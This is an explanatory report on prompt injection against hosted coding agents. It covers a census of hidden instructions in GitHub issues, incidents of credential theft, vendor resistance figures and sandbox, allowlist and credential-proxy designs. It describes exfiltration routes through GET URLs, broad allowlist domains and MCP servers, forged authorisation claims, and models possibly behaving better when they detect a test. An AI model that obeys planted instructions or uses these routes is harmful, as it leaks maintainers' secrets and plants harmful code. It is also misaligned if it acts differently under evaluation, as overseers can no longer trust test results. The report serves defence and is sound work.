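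Other gaps are harder to judge. The detector didn't look for invisible Unicode characters in issues, so it could not have found an attack like Rehberger's on Jules. It did look for them in READMEs, where only one instruction to agents used them, and that one asked for praise of a contributor's work. The census found no attacks in comments, but it may well have missed some, because its comments came only from GH Archive, which in August 2026 held about 2% of the issue volume that the crawl recorded. Manual review also can't recover an attack that the models had already discarded. The first of those models was GPT-5.6 Luna, which later proved easiest to fool, although for the screening the researchers had marked the hidden text as data and told the model never to obey it.

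On the other hand, some of the 43 attacks were probably tests by security researchers. Six sent data to services that researchers commonly use to prove that an attack has worked, and several targeted projects that pay for reports of flaws. The accounts were also well established, with a median age of 2.8 years among those that still existed. Nakibly and Babo excluded 11 clearly declared tests but kept the attacks that used these services, because such a service can receive a real secret just as easily. That rule is sensible for a project deciding what to defend against, but it means the number of criminal attempts could be well below 43.

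On balance, the figure is probably too low as a count of all attempts, because the census excludes visible text, which is the easiest way to deliver an injection. Nobody has yet measured how common visible injections are. This would be difficult because a researcher would have to distinguish them from legitimate requests and discussions of prompt injection.

### The open web

Nakibly and Babo compare their total of 16 findings per million items with about 13 per million pages on the open web. The web figure comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), who searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 typical phrases and checked the matches by hand. But that figure includes injections from two extra searches specifically for such phrases. The main collection alone contained 12,075 injections, or about 10 per million addresses.

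Even the corrected comparison means little, because the two totals count different things. Nearly all the web injections are instructions for a model to abandon its task, because the researchers searched for phrases of that kind. The GitHub total includes any hidden text written for an AI, even a polite request for reviews in Japanese. Counting only attacks, the GitHub rate is 0.3 per million.

The goals of injection writers are a more useful point of comparison. On the web, the largest group of injections is meant to spoil the output of automated readers, for instance by asking for random numbers. Many others tell AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted work. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections in the full web collection were aimed at obtaining data, and nine of those only asked the model to reveal its instructions. The GitHub collection is less than an eighth of the size,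 but 19 of its attacks were aimed at secrets. An agent on GitHub often holds an access token, while a program that gathers web pages usually has little worth stealing.

Google's security researchers also scanned the web and found mostly experiments and pranks, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

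Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models by having them summarise web pages containing injections. Small models followed the injected text in up to 8% of cases when they received the page as plain text. For commercial models such as GPT, the rate across all page formats was 0.6%. The task involved no tools, so these rates don't apply to coding agents, but small models were again the most vulnerable. In six cases a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway, so a warning in an agent's reply doesn't prove that it resisted.

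### Incidents with victims

Attempts on live agents have occasionally worked. Microsoft observed injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one attempt, somebody filed an issue in a copy of a large documentation project and disguised it as a request for a diagnostic feature. The agent opened a pull request that added invisible code to a page. If anyone had merged and published it, the code would have stolen login credentials from the site's visitors. Microsoft doesn't report that anyone merged or published it, and believes the attacker was using the copy to test which attacks work.

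The attacker at Datadog was more successful without prompt injection. In another of the company's repositories, it ran its own code by exploiting a workflow that inserted file names into a command. It pushed a harmless change to a new branch but couldn't alter the main version, because the company's rules require a pull request for that. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes a larger campaign of the same kind. Most of its 83 or more posts containing hidden commands appeared in 61 repositories within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. The posts targeted ordinary workflows that paste text into commands, with no AI involved. Radware, the security company where Nakibly and Babo work, found evidence that the commands ran in two cases. The census leaves out attacks of this type, but they reach maintainers through GitHub issues, as prompt injections do, and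 may expose the same secrets.

The altered Cline release of February 2026 is the only publicly confirmed incident covered here in which an attack linked to a hosted agent reached other people's computers. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a report that presents prompt injection as the established cause, but Cline's post-mortem does not present it as established.

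A separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public proof of concept before Khan published the full write-up, and used it on Cline's real issue agent to steal the credentials. If the investigation is right, prompt injection led to the release, but the attacker copied the method from a researcher.

For most of the flaws researchers have disclosed, nobody has reported a real attack. For example, The Hacker News (2026) found no public sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in Claude Code Action that became public that June. A theft could still have gone unnoticed.

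## How well do the models themselves resist?

Four of the five models that Nakibly and Babo tested ignored all 43 attacks found on GitHub. In 2025, tampered rule files had led two popular coding editors to run injected commands in up to 84% of tests. Models have improved since then, but the two tests are too different to measure the improvement. A model's score depends on its training, on any detector that screens what it reads, and on how hard the tester tried to fool it.

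### Training a model to rank instructions

The best-known training method is the *instruction hierarchy*, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, summarise it as ranking the system prompt first, the user's instructions second, and tool results and other outside content last. When these conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

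To teach this, a developer needs many examples of such conflicts, each with the right response. An example based on the calendar program might contain the maintainer's request for a dark theme, a tool result with the stranger's line about verse, and a closing message in ordinary prose. Training makes the model more likely to produce that message. A research method called SecAlign also includes the wrong response, here a message in verse, and trains the model to prefer the right one. Maloyan and Namiot report that SecAlign cut the attack success rate from 96% to 2%.

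OpenAI applied the hierarchy to coding in 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, which covers GPT-5-Codex, describes new training data for ignoring injections in the coding environment. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the company has since automated the attacks as well, by training an attack model, GPT-Red, through self-play. A model in self-play usually practises against an opponent that is also improving, so the attacks aren't limited to ones engineers thought of.

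Ranking sources works best when the injected text contradicts the user, which it often doesn't. If the maintainer asks the agent to deal with an issue, the line about verse is part of that issue and doesn't conflict with anything the maintainer wrote. The model still has to guess which of the stranger's instructions the maintainer would want it to follow, because no ranking of sources can determine that.

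The harness also assigns ranks to text. In the RoguePilot attack, Codespaces gave Copilot the text of an issue as its prompt, so an outsider's text had the same rank as the user's instructions. Instruction files have a similar problem. In the GitInject tests, planted instruction files misled most of the models, but most refused similar attacks in the text of pull requests and issues. A model that ranked its sources well might still follow the file and reject the instructions in the pull request, because it could not detect that the same outsider wrote both.

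It is also unclear how far this kind of training carries over to attacks unlike its examples. Maloyan and Namiot say the early results show limited generalisation.

### Screening what the agent reads

A detector is a check that runs outside the agent's main model. It can read a tool result before the harness adds it to the context, or review a proposed action before the harness carries it out. The simplest detectors look for phrases typical of injections, and simple disguises get past most of them. More complex detectors use a second language model to check whether a text contains an injection.

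The second model has the same basic weakness as the first because it also reads the attacker's words as one stretch of text. It can still help, because an attacker then has to fool two models, perhaps of different designs. Maloyan and Namiot cite a system of several cooperating models that stopped all 55 types of attack in its test.

Another approach, MELON, reruns the agent with the user's request masked and compares its actions in the two runs. If the agent still tries to send out a password, the instruction presumably came from the data it read. This is a clever test for an assistant that summarises email, but it seems harder to apply to a coding agent assigned to deal with an issue, because the legitimate changes also come from the data.

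False alarms are a bigger burden for coding agents than the error rates suggest. The developers of one detection method, PromptArmor (no relation to the security company), reported that it missed under 1% of attacks and flagged under 1% of harmless inputs. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a detector that screened 300 tool results in one task would raise about three false alarms. Run over the 142.7 million items in the GitHub census, it would flag about 1.4 million harmless ones along with the 43 attacks. Maintainers can live with a detector that adds a warning for someone to read later, but they will be tempted to turn it off if it stops the agent each time.

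The more serious doubt is whether detectors work against attackers who try to evade them. Maloyan and Namiot compare the published error rates of six detectors with results from Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to the defence. At most 12% of attacks got through according to the published figures, but between 78% and 93% of the adaptive attacks did.

Those results are the core of the review Maloyan and Namiot published in January 2026. They drew on 78 studies and 18 defences and concluded that most defences stop less than half of sophisticated adaptive attacks. They ran no tests of their own, and some of their numbers are inconsistent. They count 18 defences in their summary but 12 in their list of contributions. They also say in one place that attacks succeeded more than 78% of the time against every defence Nasr and colleagues tested, and in another that the figure was more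 than 90%.

The review reports that over 85% of attack types compromised at least one major platform. This isn't the rate at which attacks succeed, since a single weak product could account for most of it. The review also rates five coding products from "low" to "critical" vulnerability, but it bases those ratings on features such as whether a user can switch off approval, not on how well the underlying models resist.

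The review's literature search ended in December 2025, so it covers no models released in 2026, and maintainers can't use it to estimate how often a current model would follow a planted instruction. The only vendor system card it discusses is for Claude 3.7, for which Anthropic reported blocking 88% of injections. The review does give good reason to discount a detector's score when the developer tested it only on attacks written in advance.

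### What a success rate measures

In a *fixed* test, the tester writes the attacks beforehand and gives every model the same ones. This takes little work and makes the models comparable. But a vendor may have trained its model on very similar text, and a real attacker whose attempt fails can write another.

An *adaptive* attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt. The attacker may make random changes and keep whichever help, or train a second model that earns a reward for each success. An attacker with access to the target model's weights can also calculate which changes to the text would push the model towards the wanted response, but outsiders don't have that access to closed models such as Claude or GPT. Adaptive results are closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, but they depend on the attacker's skill and budget, so two vendors that both report an "adaptive" test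 may have put very different amounts of effort into it.

The defence StruQ gives the model instructions and data in separate channels, and its developers report that fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded. Maloyan and Namiot note that this figure covers only attacks that don't use optimisation, so it excludes the methods that were most effective against the detectors.

Results also vary with the number of attempts, the product's safeguards and the kind of work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, broke results down by all three. VentureBeat reports that in a constrained coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts with no safeguards switched on. That is a good result, though the true success rate could still be nearly 2%.

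Opus 4.6 did much worse when it used extended thinking and operated a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Across all the tests, the rate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6% depending on the conditions, so no single figure describes its resistance.

The coding result should reassure a maintainer only to the extent that the agent sticks to coding. Some coding agents also use a browser, as Devin did in Rehberger's tests.

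### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A success rate of 1% sounds low. Suppose that an attacker makes 100 attempts and that they are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. Each attempt fails with probability 0.99, so all 100 fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate, the attacker has better than even odds after 69 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance of success in 100 attempts is just under 10%, and even odds take 693 attempts. An attacker can most easily make that many attempts where a pipeline agent answers every issue.

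Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be very wrong. Against Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker's success rate reached 78.6% after 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 79% after only eight, and failure in all 200 would have been practically impossible. Evidently, the model kept resisting in some cases however often the attacker tried.

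As an extreme example, suppose one of 100 attack texts always fools a certain model and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while an attacker who sends each text once is certain to succeed. Both have a 1% chance on the first attempt, as the formula assumes, but the formula gives a 63% chance of success over 100 attempts.

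The odds can also change during a campaign. An attacker who learns from failures may do better over time. If the success rate per attempt rose from 1% to 5% after the first 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be about 95%. But maintainers may notice a run of odd issues and block the account, or the vendor may replace the model halfway through.

The 63% figure is the chance that a model performs an injected action at least once, given 100 attempts that reach it. It does not predict how many projects will suffer a theft. Somebody first has to make those attempts, and the GitHub census found only 43 hidden ones in all. Even if the model complies, the network limits and permissions around it may stop the action. The formula is useful mainly as a warning against treating a small percentage as zero.

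### The figures from 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5-Codex ignored 98% of injections during coding tasks. Its predecessor, codex-1, also scored 98%, so either the new training made no measurable difference or the test was too easy to reveal one. The second seems quite likely, since the examples OpenAI gives are attempts to make the agent abandon its task or end with a set phrase. Neither directly tests for the harms OpenAI warns about, which are leaked code, backdoors and deleted files. OpenAI does not state how many times it tried each attack.

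That month, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) published *Your AI, My Shell*, which reported the tests on Cursor and GitHub Copilot in which attacks succeeded 41% to 84% of the time. They built the 314 attack texts from an open-source library of security tests, covering 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Their testing software, AIShellJack, used the same template to put each text into a rule file. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

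The attacks didn't adapt to the model, so the high rates don't reflect an unusually persistent attacker. Using rule files to deliver the attacks probably raised the rates a good deal, since the agent is supposed to obey those files. Liu and colleagues also turned on the setting that lets the editor run commands without asking. That was a reasonable way to measure the model, because requiring approval would have tested the developer's attention instead, but it means the rates overestimate the harm to developers who do read each approval prompt.

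Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both tests. Vendors have also begun to use automated attackers and to report results by type of work and number of attempts. There is no direct before-and-after comparison for AIShellJack. Liu and colleagues returned to the subject in 2026, but their results were for Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot 1.102 with the 2025 models.

### The figures from 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions on its use. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the system card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for coding injections under adaptive attack with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. This is a large improvement within one vendor's test.

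The risk implied by the 0.41% figure depends on what Anthropic counted. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once, which would worry the owner of a pipeline agent. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the attacker's chance after all 200 is only 0.41%.

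A newer model isn't always more resistant. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. But it scored between Opus 4.8 and an earlier model, Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use safety tests.

OpenAI updated its figures for GPT-5.6 on 3 August 2026. The largest version, Sol, failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red. Direct attacks come from the user, so that rate has little bearing on attacks hidden in an issue filed by a stranger. Indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. TechRepublic explains that indirect attacks can arrive through emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories or tool responses, and that the percentages measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments. They are not the probability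 of a break-in at a real company, and because they average over several kinds of content, they don't give a separate rate for coding.

Luna's results are a good reason not to make much of small differences in score. Luna was the most resistant of the three models by OpenAI's measure, but it was the only one that complied with any of the attacks replayed from GitHub. The replay was small, and Luna may be weak at sorting issues in particular. Still, a maintainer who chose Luna for an issue-sorting agent because it had the lowest percentage would have picked the model that did worst on real issues.

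| Model and date | What the attack targeted | Conditions | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex, September 2025 | Coding tasks in Codex | OpenAI's own set of attacks | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | A constrained coding environment | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | A graphical interface, with extended thinking | 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
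| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The same | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The same | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Agents reading outside content of several kinds | Average over OpenAI's test environments | 3.77% |

The rows don't form a ranking. OpenAI's 3.77% and Anthropic's 0.41% come from different attackers, different tasks and possibly different ways of counting, and either company might have got the other's result on the other's test. Comparing vendors requires running the same attacks on all of their models, as Isbarov and colleagues partly did in GitInject. Both companies have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and the older percentages don't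 apply to them.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. But in a separate audit of its behaviour, the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. The audit did not test injection, but several of the attacks on GitHub relied on claims of this kind, including a hidden note stating that an issue had already passed review.

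Models may also behave better in a test than at work if they can tell the two apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider the model's awareness of being evaluated. The same doubt applies to injection tests. A planted instruction to end with a silly phrase looks like a test, so a model that has learned to recognize tests could pass and still trust a well-forged error report.

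## How do vendors limit what the agent can reach and send?

Any model may one day follow a planted instruction, however well it scores. David C recommends *containment*, which means using ordinary software to limit the damage when that happens. Vendors of hosted agents do this mainly by restricting the files, networks and credentials that the agent can reach.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox has to isolate both files and the network. Without network isolation, an agent steered by injected instructions can send out any private data it finds inside the sandbox. If files aren't isolated, the agent may be able to get around the network limits by altering files outside its folder and breaking out of the sandbox. A hosted machine provides much of the file isolation because it holds little besides the project. The vendors differ more in how they handle the network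 and credentials.

Anthropic also wrote that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". That is too strong, because harmful code can still leave the sandbox among the changes the user asked for. Sandboxes can also have flaws. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported such flaws in leading coding agents (*Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*).

### Codex cloud: secrets first, then the agent

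OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases in each Codex cloud task. In the setup phase, a script chosen by the environment's owner installs the packages the project needs. The script has internet access and can read the secrets the owner has stored. Codex removes the secrets before the second phase, in which the agent works offline unless the owner has turned on internet access.

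This order protects the secrets because injected text has no effect until a model reads it. Suppose the calendar program's setup script needs a password to download a private package. The password is no longer in the environment by the time the agent reads the stranger's issue, so the agent has no password to give away even if it follows every instruction in the issue.

The protection applies only to keys that the owner saves as secrets. OpenAI also lets owners define ordinary environment variables, which stay in place for the whole task, so a key saved as a variable is available to the agent. The setup script can also leave copies of a secret behind. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a script that puts a GitHub token into git's settings so that it can download private code. Git keeps those settings in a file, and removing the secret from the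 environment doesn't remove the token from that file.

The two-phase design doesn't address ordinary malware. If setup installs a malicious package, the package's code runs with access to both the secrets and the internet.

To save time, Codex saves a copy of the container after setup and starts later tasks from it. According to OpenAI's documentation from shortly before the September relaunch, the copy lasts up to 12 hours, and on business plans everyone who uses the environment shares it. Codex makes the copy before the agent starts, so an agent steered by injected instructions shouldn't be able to plant anything in it for the next task, which Cline's issue agent could do in its shared cache.

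### What an allowlist entry really allows

An owner who turns on internet access for Codex can limit it by destination and by type of request. Every web request has a *method*, such as GET, which retrieves a page or file, or POST, which submits data like a completed form. OpenAI offers a setting that permits only GET and two similar methods, HEAD and OPTIONS, and blocks the methods that programs normally use to upload, change or delete data.

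Restricting HTTP methods makes leaks harder but doesn't prevent them, because a GET request can still carry data in its URL, as in Rehberger's attack on Jules. The restriction is therefore most useful when combined with a short list of allowed destinations, where no attacker would receive the URL.

A short list may also allow more than it appears to, because the products interpret entries differently. GitHub says that an entry for a domain in Copilot's firewall also covers every subdomain, though an owner can enter a full web address to allow only one part of a site. In Anthropic's product, an entry covers subdomains only if the owner marks it with an asterisk. Both OpenAI's preset and Anthropic's default list contain azure.com. In Codex, that entry allowed connections to Rehberger's rented machine, but under Anthropic's rule it shouldn't.

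Anthropic's default list has a similar gap, since it allows every subdomain of amazonaws.com, where Amazon's customers can rent storage. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* warns against allowing even Amazon's storage in a single region, because an injected agent could use it to send data out, and tells customers to enter the exact address they need. Anthropic probably allows every subdomain because many development tools download files from Amazon's servers. But an owner worried about data theft would do better to switch off the default list and name the few sites the project uses.

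### Copilot's firewall and its gaps

GitHub gives each session of Copilot cloud agent a temporary environment, which it says it destroys afterwards so that no state carries over to the next run. A firewall is on by default and always lets Copilot contact GitHub. The recommended allowlist adds the usual sources of software packages, the services that verify websites' security certificates, and the sites from which Copilot downloads a browser for testing.

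When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. If Copilot tried to contact an unfamiliar server while choosing colours for a calendar, the maintainer has a reason to look at the issue's raw text. Many warnings will have innocent causes, such as an agent trying to read a manual.

GitHub says the firewall covers only processes that Copilot starts through its command-line tool, and works only inside the GitHub Actions environment. It doesn't cover MCP servers or anything started by the owner's setup steps. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get around it, and that owners shouldn't consider it a comprehensive security solution.

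The gap for MCP servers seems the most serious of these because Copilot uses them during the task, when it may already have read a stranger's instructions. Setup steps run before Copilot starts work, much like the setup phase in Codex. If the calendar project adds an MCP server that fetches web pages, an agent following a stranger's instructions can use it to fetch a page that the firewall would have blocked. The owner may not realise this, since the firewall setting still shows as enabled.

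Copilot also keeps its secrets while it works, whereas Codex removes them. GitHub stores these separately as "Agents" secrets. GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* gives the example of a company's token for an internal package registry. Copilot receives these secrets as environment variables, but not those stored for Actions, Codespaces or Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages. Copilot therefore doesn't receive a publishing key that the project stores for its release workflow.

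GitHub hides the values of secrets in the session log. This keeps people who read the log from seeing them, but an agent steered by prompt injection can still use the values directly in its commands.

Copilot gets its own token for the repository. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* explains that the agent can't access any repository except the one it is working in, and GitHub limits its pushes to a single branch. Companies can restrict the default permissions of `GITHUB_TOKEN`, the token that workflows normally use and that the setup steps use too. Administrators can easily overlook GitHub's note that this policy doesn't affect the token Copilot gets for its session.

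The firewall also has to let Copilot reach GitHub, so it couldn't stop the Comment and Control attack from leaking data through a pull request.

### Claude Code: a key the agent can use but not see

Each Claude Code cloud session runs in its own virtual machine, with one of three levels of network access. *None* blocks ordinary outbound traffic, *Limited* allows a list of domains, and *Full* allows any domain. New environments start at *Limited*, with a default list of package registries and other development sites.

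The None setting doesn't cut the machine off completely. Anthropic lists several kinds of traffic that bypass the allowlist at every level. GitHub operations go through a separate proxy, and *connectors*, which link Claude to outside services through MCP, go through Anthropic's servers. If a developer has connected an error tracker, a forged error report like Tenet's could reach the agent at None as well as at Full. Claude Code also has to contact the model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this connection may let data leave the machine even when the network is off.

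The GitHub proxy is the most distinctive part of the design. A proxy is a go-between that receives a program's requests and passes them on. Suppose Claude has finished the dark theme and wants to push it to a branch:

1. The git program on the machine sends the change to Anthropic's proxy, with a short-lived credential that is valid only for that session.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the type of operation.
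3. If both are acceptable, the proxy replaces the credential with the user's real GitHub token and forwards the change to GitHub.

Anthropic explains that the real token never enters the machine, so an agent hijacked by prompt injection could search the entire disk without finding it. An attack like RoguePilot would get only the short-lived substitute.

A credential proxy prevents the theft of a token but not its misuse. A steered agent can still send a harmful push through the proxy, which will attach the real token and so become a second confused deputy. The proxy therefore needs rules about which operations to forward. Anthropic's proxy rejects attempts to delete a branch or push a tag (a label that often marks a release), and it accepts requests to GitHub's API only for repositories attached to the session.

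Anthropic's proxy no longer restricts which branches a push can update. In 2025, Anthropic said the proxy checked, for example, that Claude was pushing only to the configured branch, and an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* documentation still limited pushes to the current working branch. Owners now have to restrict pushes with GitHub's branch protection rules, and a rule that the user's own account can bypass doesn't stop the session either. This matters most for senior maintainers, who are most likely to be able to bypass these rules.

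Anthropic has since extended the same idea to other keys. The earlier edition said that cloud environments had no secrets store and that users should not put credentials in them. Users can now save a *network secret*, which consists of a key and the sites that should receive it. Claude sends a request without the key, and Anthropic adds it after the request leaves the machine.

Adding a network secret also opens the network slightly, because sessions can then reach the listed sites even if the allowlist would have blocked them. A steered agent can do anything on those sites that the key permits, so a read-only key would be safer. If the key saved for the calendar project can delete customers' appointments, the agent can delete them without seeing the key.

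OpenAI recommends the same technique to developers who build their own agents on its platform, advising them to keep other companies' credentials outside the agent's environment and, where possible, have a broker add them to approved requests. Codex cloud instead provides secrets during setup and then withdraws them, which works for a password that only downloads packages. Anthropic's network secrets work only after setup, so they suit tests that call a paid service, but a setup script can't use them to download a private package.

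### Cursor, Devin and Jules

Cursor's cloud agents can reach the whole internet by default, and they run every terminal command without asking. Cursor itself warns that an attacker could trick the agent into uploading code to a malicious website. Devin and Jules also had open outbound access when Rehberger tested them in 2025.

Customers can restrict Cursor's agents to a default list of sites plus their own additions, or to their own list alone. Even in the strictest mode, agents can still reach Cursor's services and code-hosting sites, for the same reason that Copilot's firewall allows access to GitHub.

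Cursor has three settings for confidential values. A build secret is available only while Cursor builds the environment, which resembles the setup phase in Codex. An environment variable is visible to the agent. Commands can use a *runtime secret*, but Cursor replaces its value with a placeholder in the text the model receives, in the transcript and in commits. This prevents an agent from accidentally printing a password into a pull request. A runtime secret is weaker than a credential proxy against a steered agent, because the real value is still on the machine where the agent runs its commands.

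Cursor also stores copies of the machine's disk, so that an agent can resume without repeating the setup. It deletes a copy after 30 days without use, and customers can't delete copies on demand. A customer who discovers an injection should therefore replace any secret that might be on the disk, rather than wait for Cursor to delete the copies.

The table compares the four products whose vendors document these details. It leaves out code the agent has pushed, which remains on GitHub in every case.

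| | Codex cloud | Copilot cloud agent | Claude Code cloud sessions | Cursor cloud agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default outbound access | None once the agent starts | An allowlist, for commands the agent runs | An allowlist, with some traffic outside it | Open |
| Where secrets are | In the container during setup, then removed | In the environment throughout | Network secrets stay outside the machine. Ordinary variables are inside | Runtime secrets are on the machine but hidden from the model. Build secrets exist only during the build |
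| How the repository credential is held | OpenAI copies in the code before the agent starts, and the user decides whether to open a pull request | A session token for one repository | The real token stays outside. The machine has a short-lived substitute | Cursor's GitHub app has read and write access |
| What outlives the session | A copy of the container after setup, for up to 12 hours | Nothing from the environment | A copy of the disk after setup, for about seven days. An idle session's files, until Anthropic reclaims the machine | Copies of the disk, until 30 days without use. Conversations, indefinitely by default |

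The vendors also differ in who can change the limits. According to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, a company can keep the firewall on in all its repositories and prevent them from adding their own allowlist entries, though by default each repository decides. In Cursor, a user's own network setting overrides the team's unless the company has an Enterprise plan and locks the team's setting. Anthropic lets a company offer its members a shared environment with a standard allowlist, but the company can't impose an allowlist on every member's environments.

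### One request under three settings

Suppose the calendar program can sync with a paid service, and the owner has saved the service's key as an ordinary environment variable. A stranger opens an issue asking for a dark theme and hides an instruction in it for the agent to send the key to the stranger's website, and the model follows it.

The agent also needs to do its legitimate work, which includes downloading a colour library, reading a web page about contrast and running the tests, one of which contacts the calendar service.

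| Setting | The harmful request | The honest work |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Fails | Most tests run. The agent can't download the library, read the page or test synchronisation |
| Narrow allowlist: the package registry and the calendar service | Fails, because the stranger's website isn't on the list | The library and all the tests work. The agent can't read the page |
| Open access | Succeeds | Everything works |

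The narrow allowlist looks like the best choice here because it stops the theft and blocks only one web page. It works because the owner knew in advance which two sites the project needed, and the stranger can't collect the key through either one. With a preset of seventy domains, the owner would have less reason to be confident that none of them could be used to collect the key.

None of the three settings would stop the agent from putting the key in its proposed change or weakening the password check. If the repository is public and the product publishes the change automatically, the stranger can read the key in the published change.

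Moving the key would help more than changing the network settings. If the owner stored it as a secret in Codex, the agent would have no key to leak, but the synchronisation test would fail without it. If the owner stored it as a network secret in Claude Code, the test would pass and the theft would fail, even with open network access. The stranger could then try to make the agent misuse the calendar service. That risk is real but smaller than losing the key, because the stranger would have to manipulate the agent each time.

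### What the limits cost users

Keeping the agent offline causes few problems when the owner knows what the project needs, because the setup script can install everything before the agent starts editing and testing. It is harder when the agent finds halfway through a task that it needs another package. In the forum thread about Codex secrets, users had trouble with downloads that failed because the container lost internet access after setup, and with the private packages they then had to fetch during setup.

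Programs that use a live service are harder to accommodate. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, another forum thread, a user describes a program that calls several language models and needs their keys for as long as the container runs. Codex removes secrets after setup, so the user would have to store the keys as ordinary variables and turn on internet access. This would meet a legitimate need, but it would also remove both protections that the two-phase design provides.

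Documentation is harder to allowlist than package registries because a useful manual could be on almost any website. OpenAI partly solves this in the version of Codex that runs on a developer's computer. By default, its search tool uses an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching pages live, so the agent can look something up while its commands stay offline. Because the tool doesn't contact the pages themselves, an attacker can't get data out by having the agent visit one. The indexed text could still contain an injection, and OpenAI advises users to treat it as untrusted.

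Proxies also break some software. Anthropic warns that some package managers, including the JavaScript tool Bun, don't work properly behind its security proxy. Anthropic's GitHub proxy also blocks one of GitHub's two programming interfaces, which disables the usual commands for working with issues and pull requests. Claude has built-in tools for these tasks, but a project's own scripts may need rewriting.

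These failures affect security as well as convenience, because the quickest fix is usually to allow too much. Cursor's agents upload screenshots and videos of their work to an address that customers with a restricted list have to add by hand, and Cursor warns them against using the broad Amazon entry for this. OpenAI admits that finding the right domains can take some trial and error. After several failed tasks, a user may well choose unrestricted access just to get the next one finished.

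In Claude Code, a running session picks up a change to its network settings within about a minute, so the owner can begin with a short list of allowed sites and add others as the agent needs them, without starting over. An owner who notices something suspicious can also use these settings to block most of a running session's outbound traffic, although the connections to GitHub and the model stay open.

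## How do vendors control what the agent reads and what its work can change?

Network and credential limits apply while the agent is working. Vendors also control who can give the agent a task and whose text it receives at the start, and what has to happen before its changes take effect at the end. The control at the end matters most for harmful code, such as a weakened password check in the calendar program, because network limits don't stop such code.

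### Who may start the agent

Only people with write access to a repository can start Copilot cloud agent, and GitHub never passes it comments from anyone else. A stranger therefore can't start Copilot by commenting on the calendar project, or leave a comment for it to read later. In August 2025, GitHub also made Copilot respond only to comments that mention it by name. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) explains that this lets people leave notes on a pull request without Copilot taking them as commands.

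Automations, which start Copilot on a schedule or in response to an event, have tighter rules. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, they work only in private and internal repositories, and by default they ignore events caused by people without write access. Owners can turn that protection off. Since August 2026, a comment containing a phrase the user has chosen can also start an automation (GitHub, *Trigger Copilot automations with comments*, 2026). An automation is private to the person who created it, so the repository's administrators can't read its instructions until it runs and produces a session log.

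All these rules check who started the task, but someone else may have written its text. When the maintainer assigns the stranger's issue to Copilot, the run counts as started by a trusted person, and the stranger's text becomes part of the prompt. The line about verse gets through because it is visible. GitHub also lets people start Copilot from Slack, Teams, Jira and Linear, where it can read the conversation or an item's history. People who can't write to the repository may well be able to post in those places.

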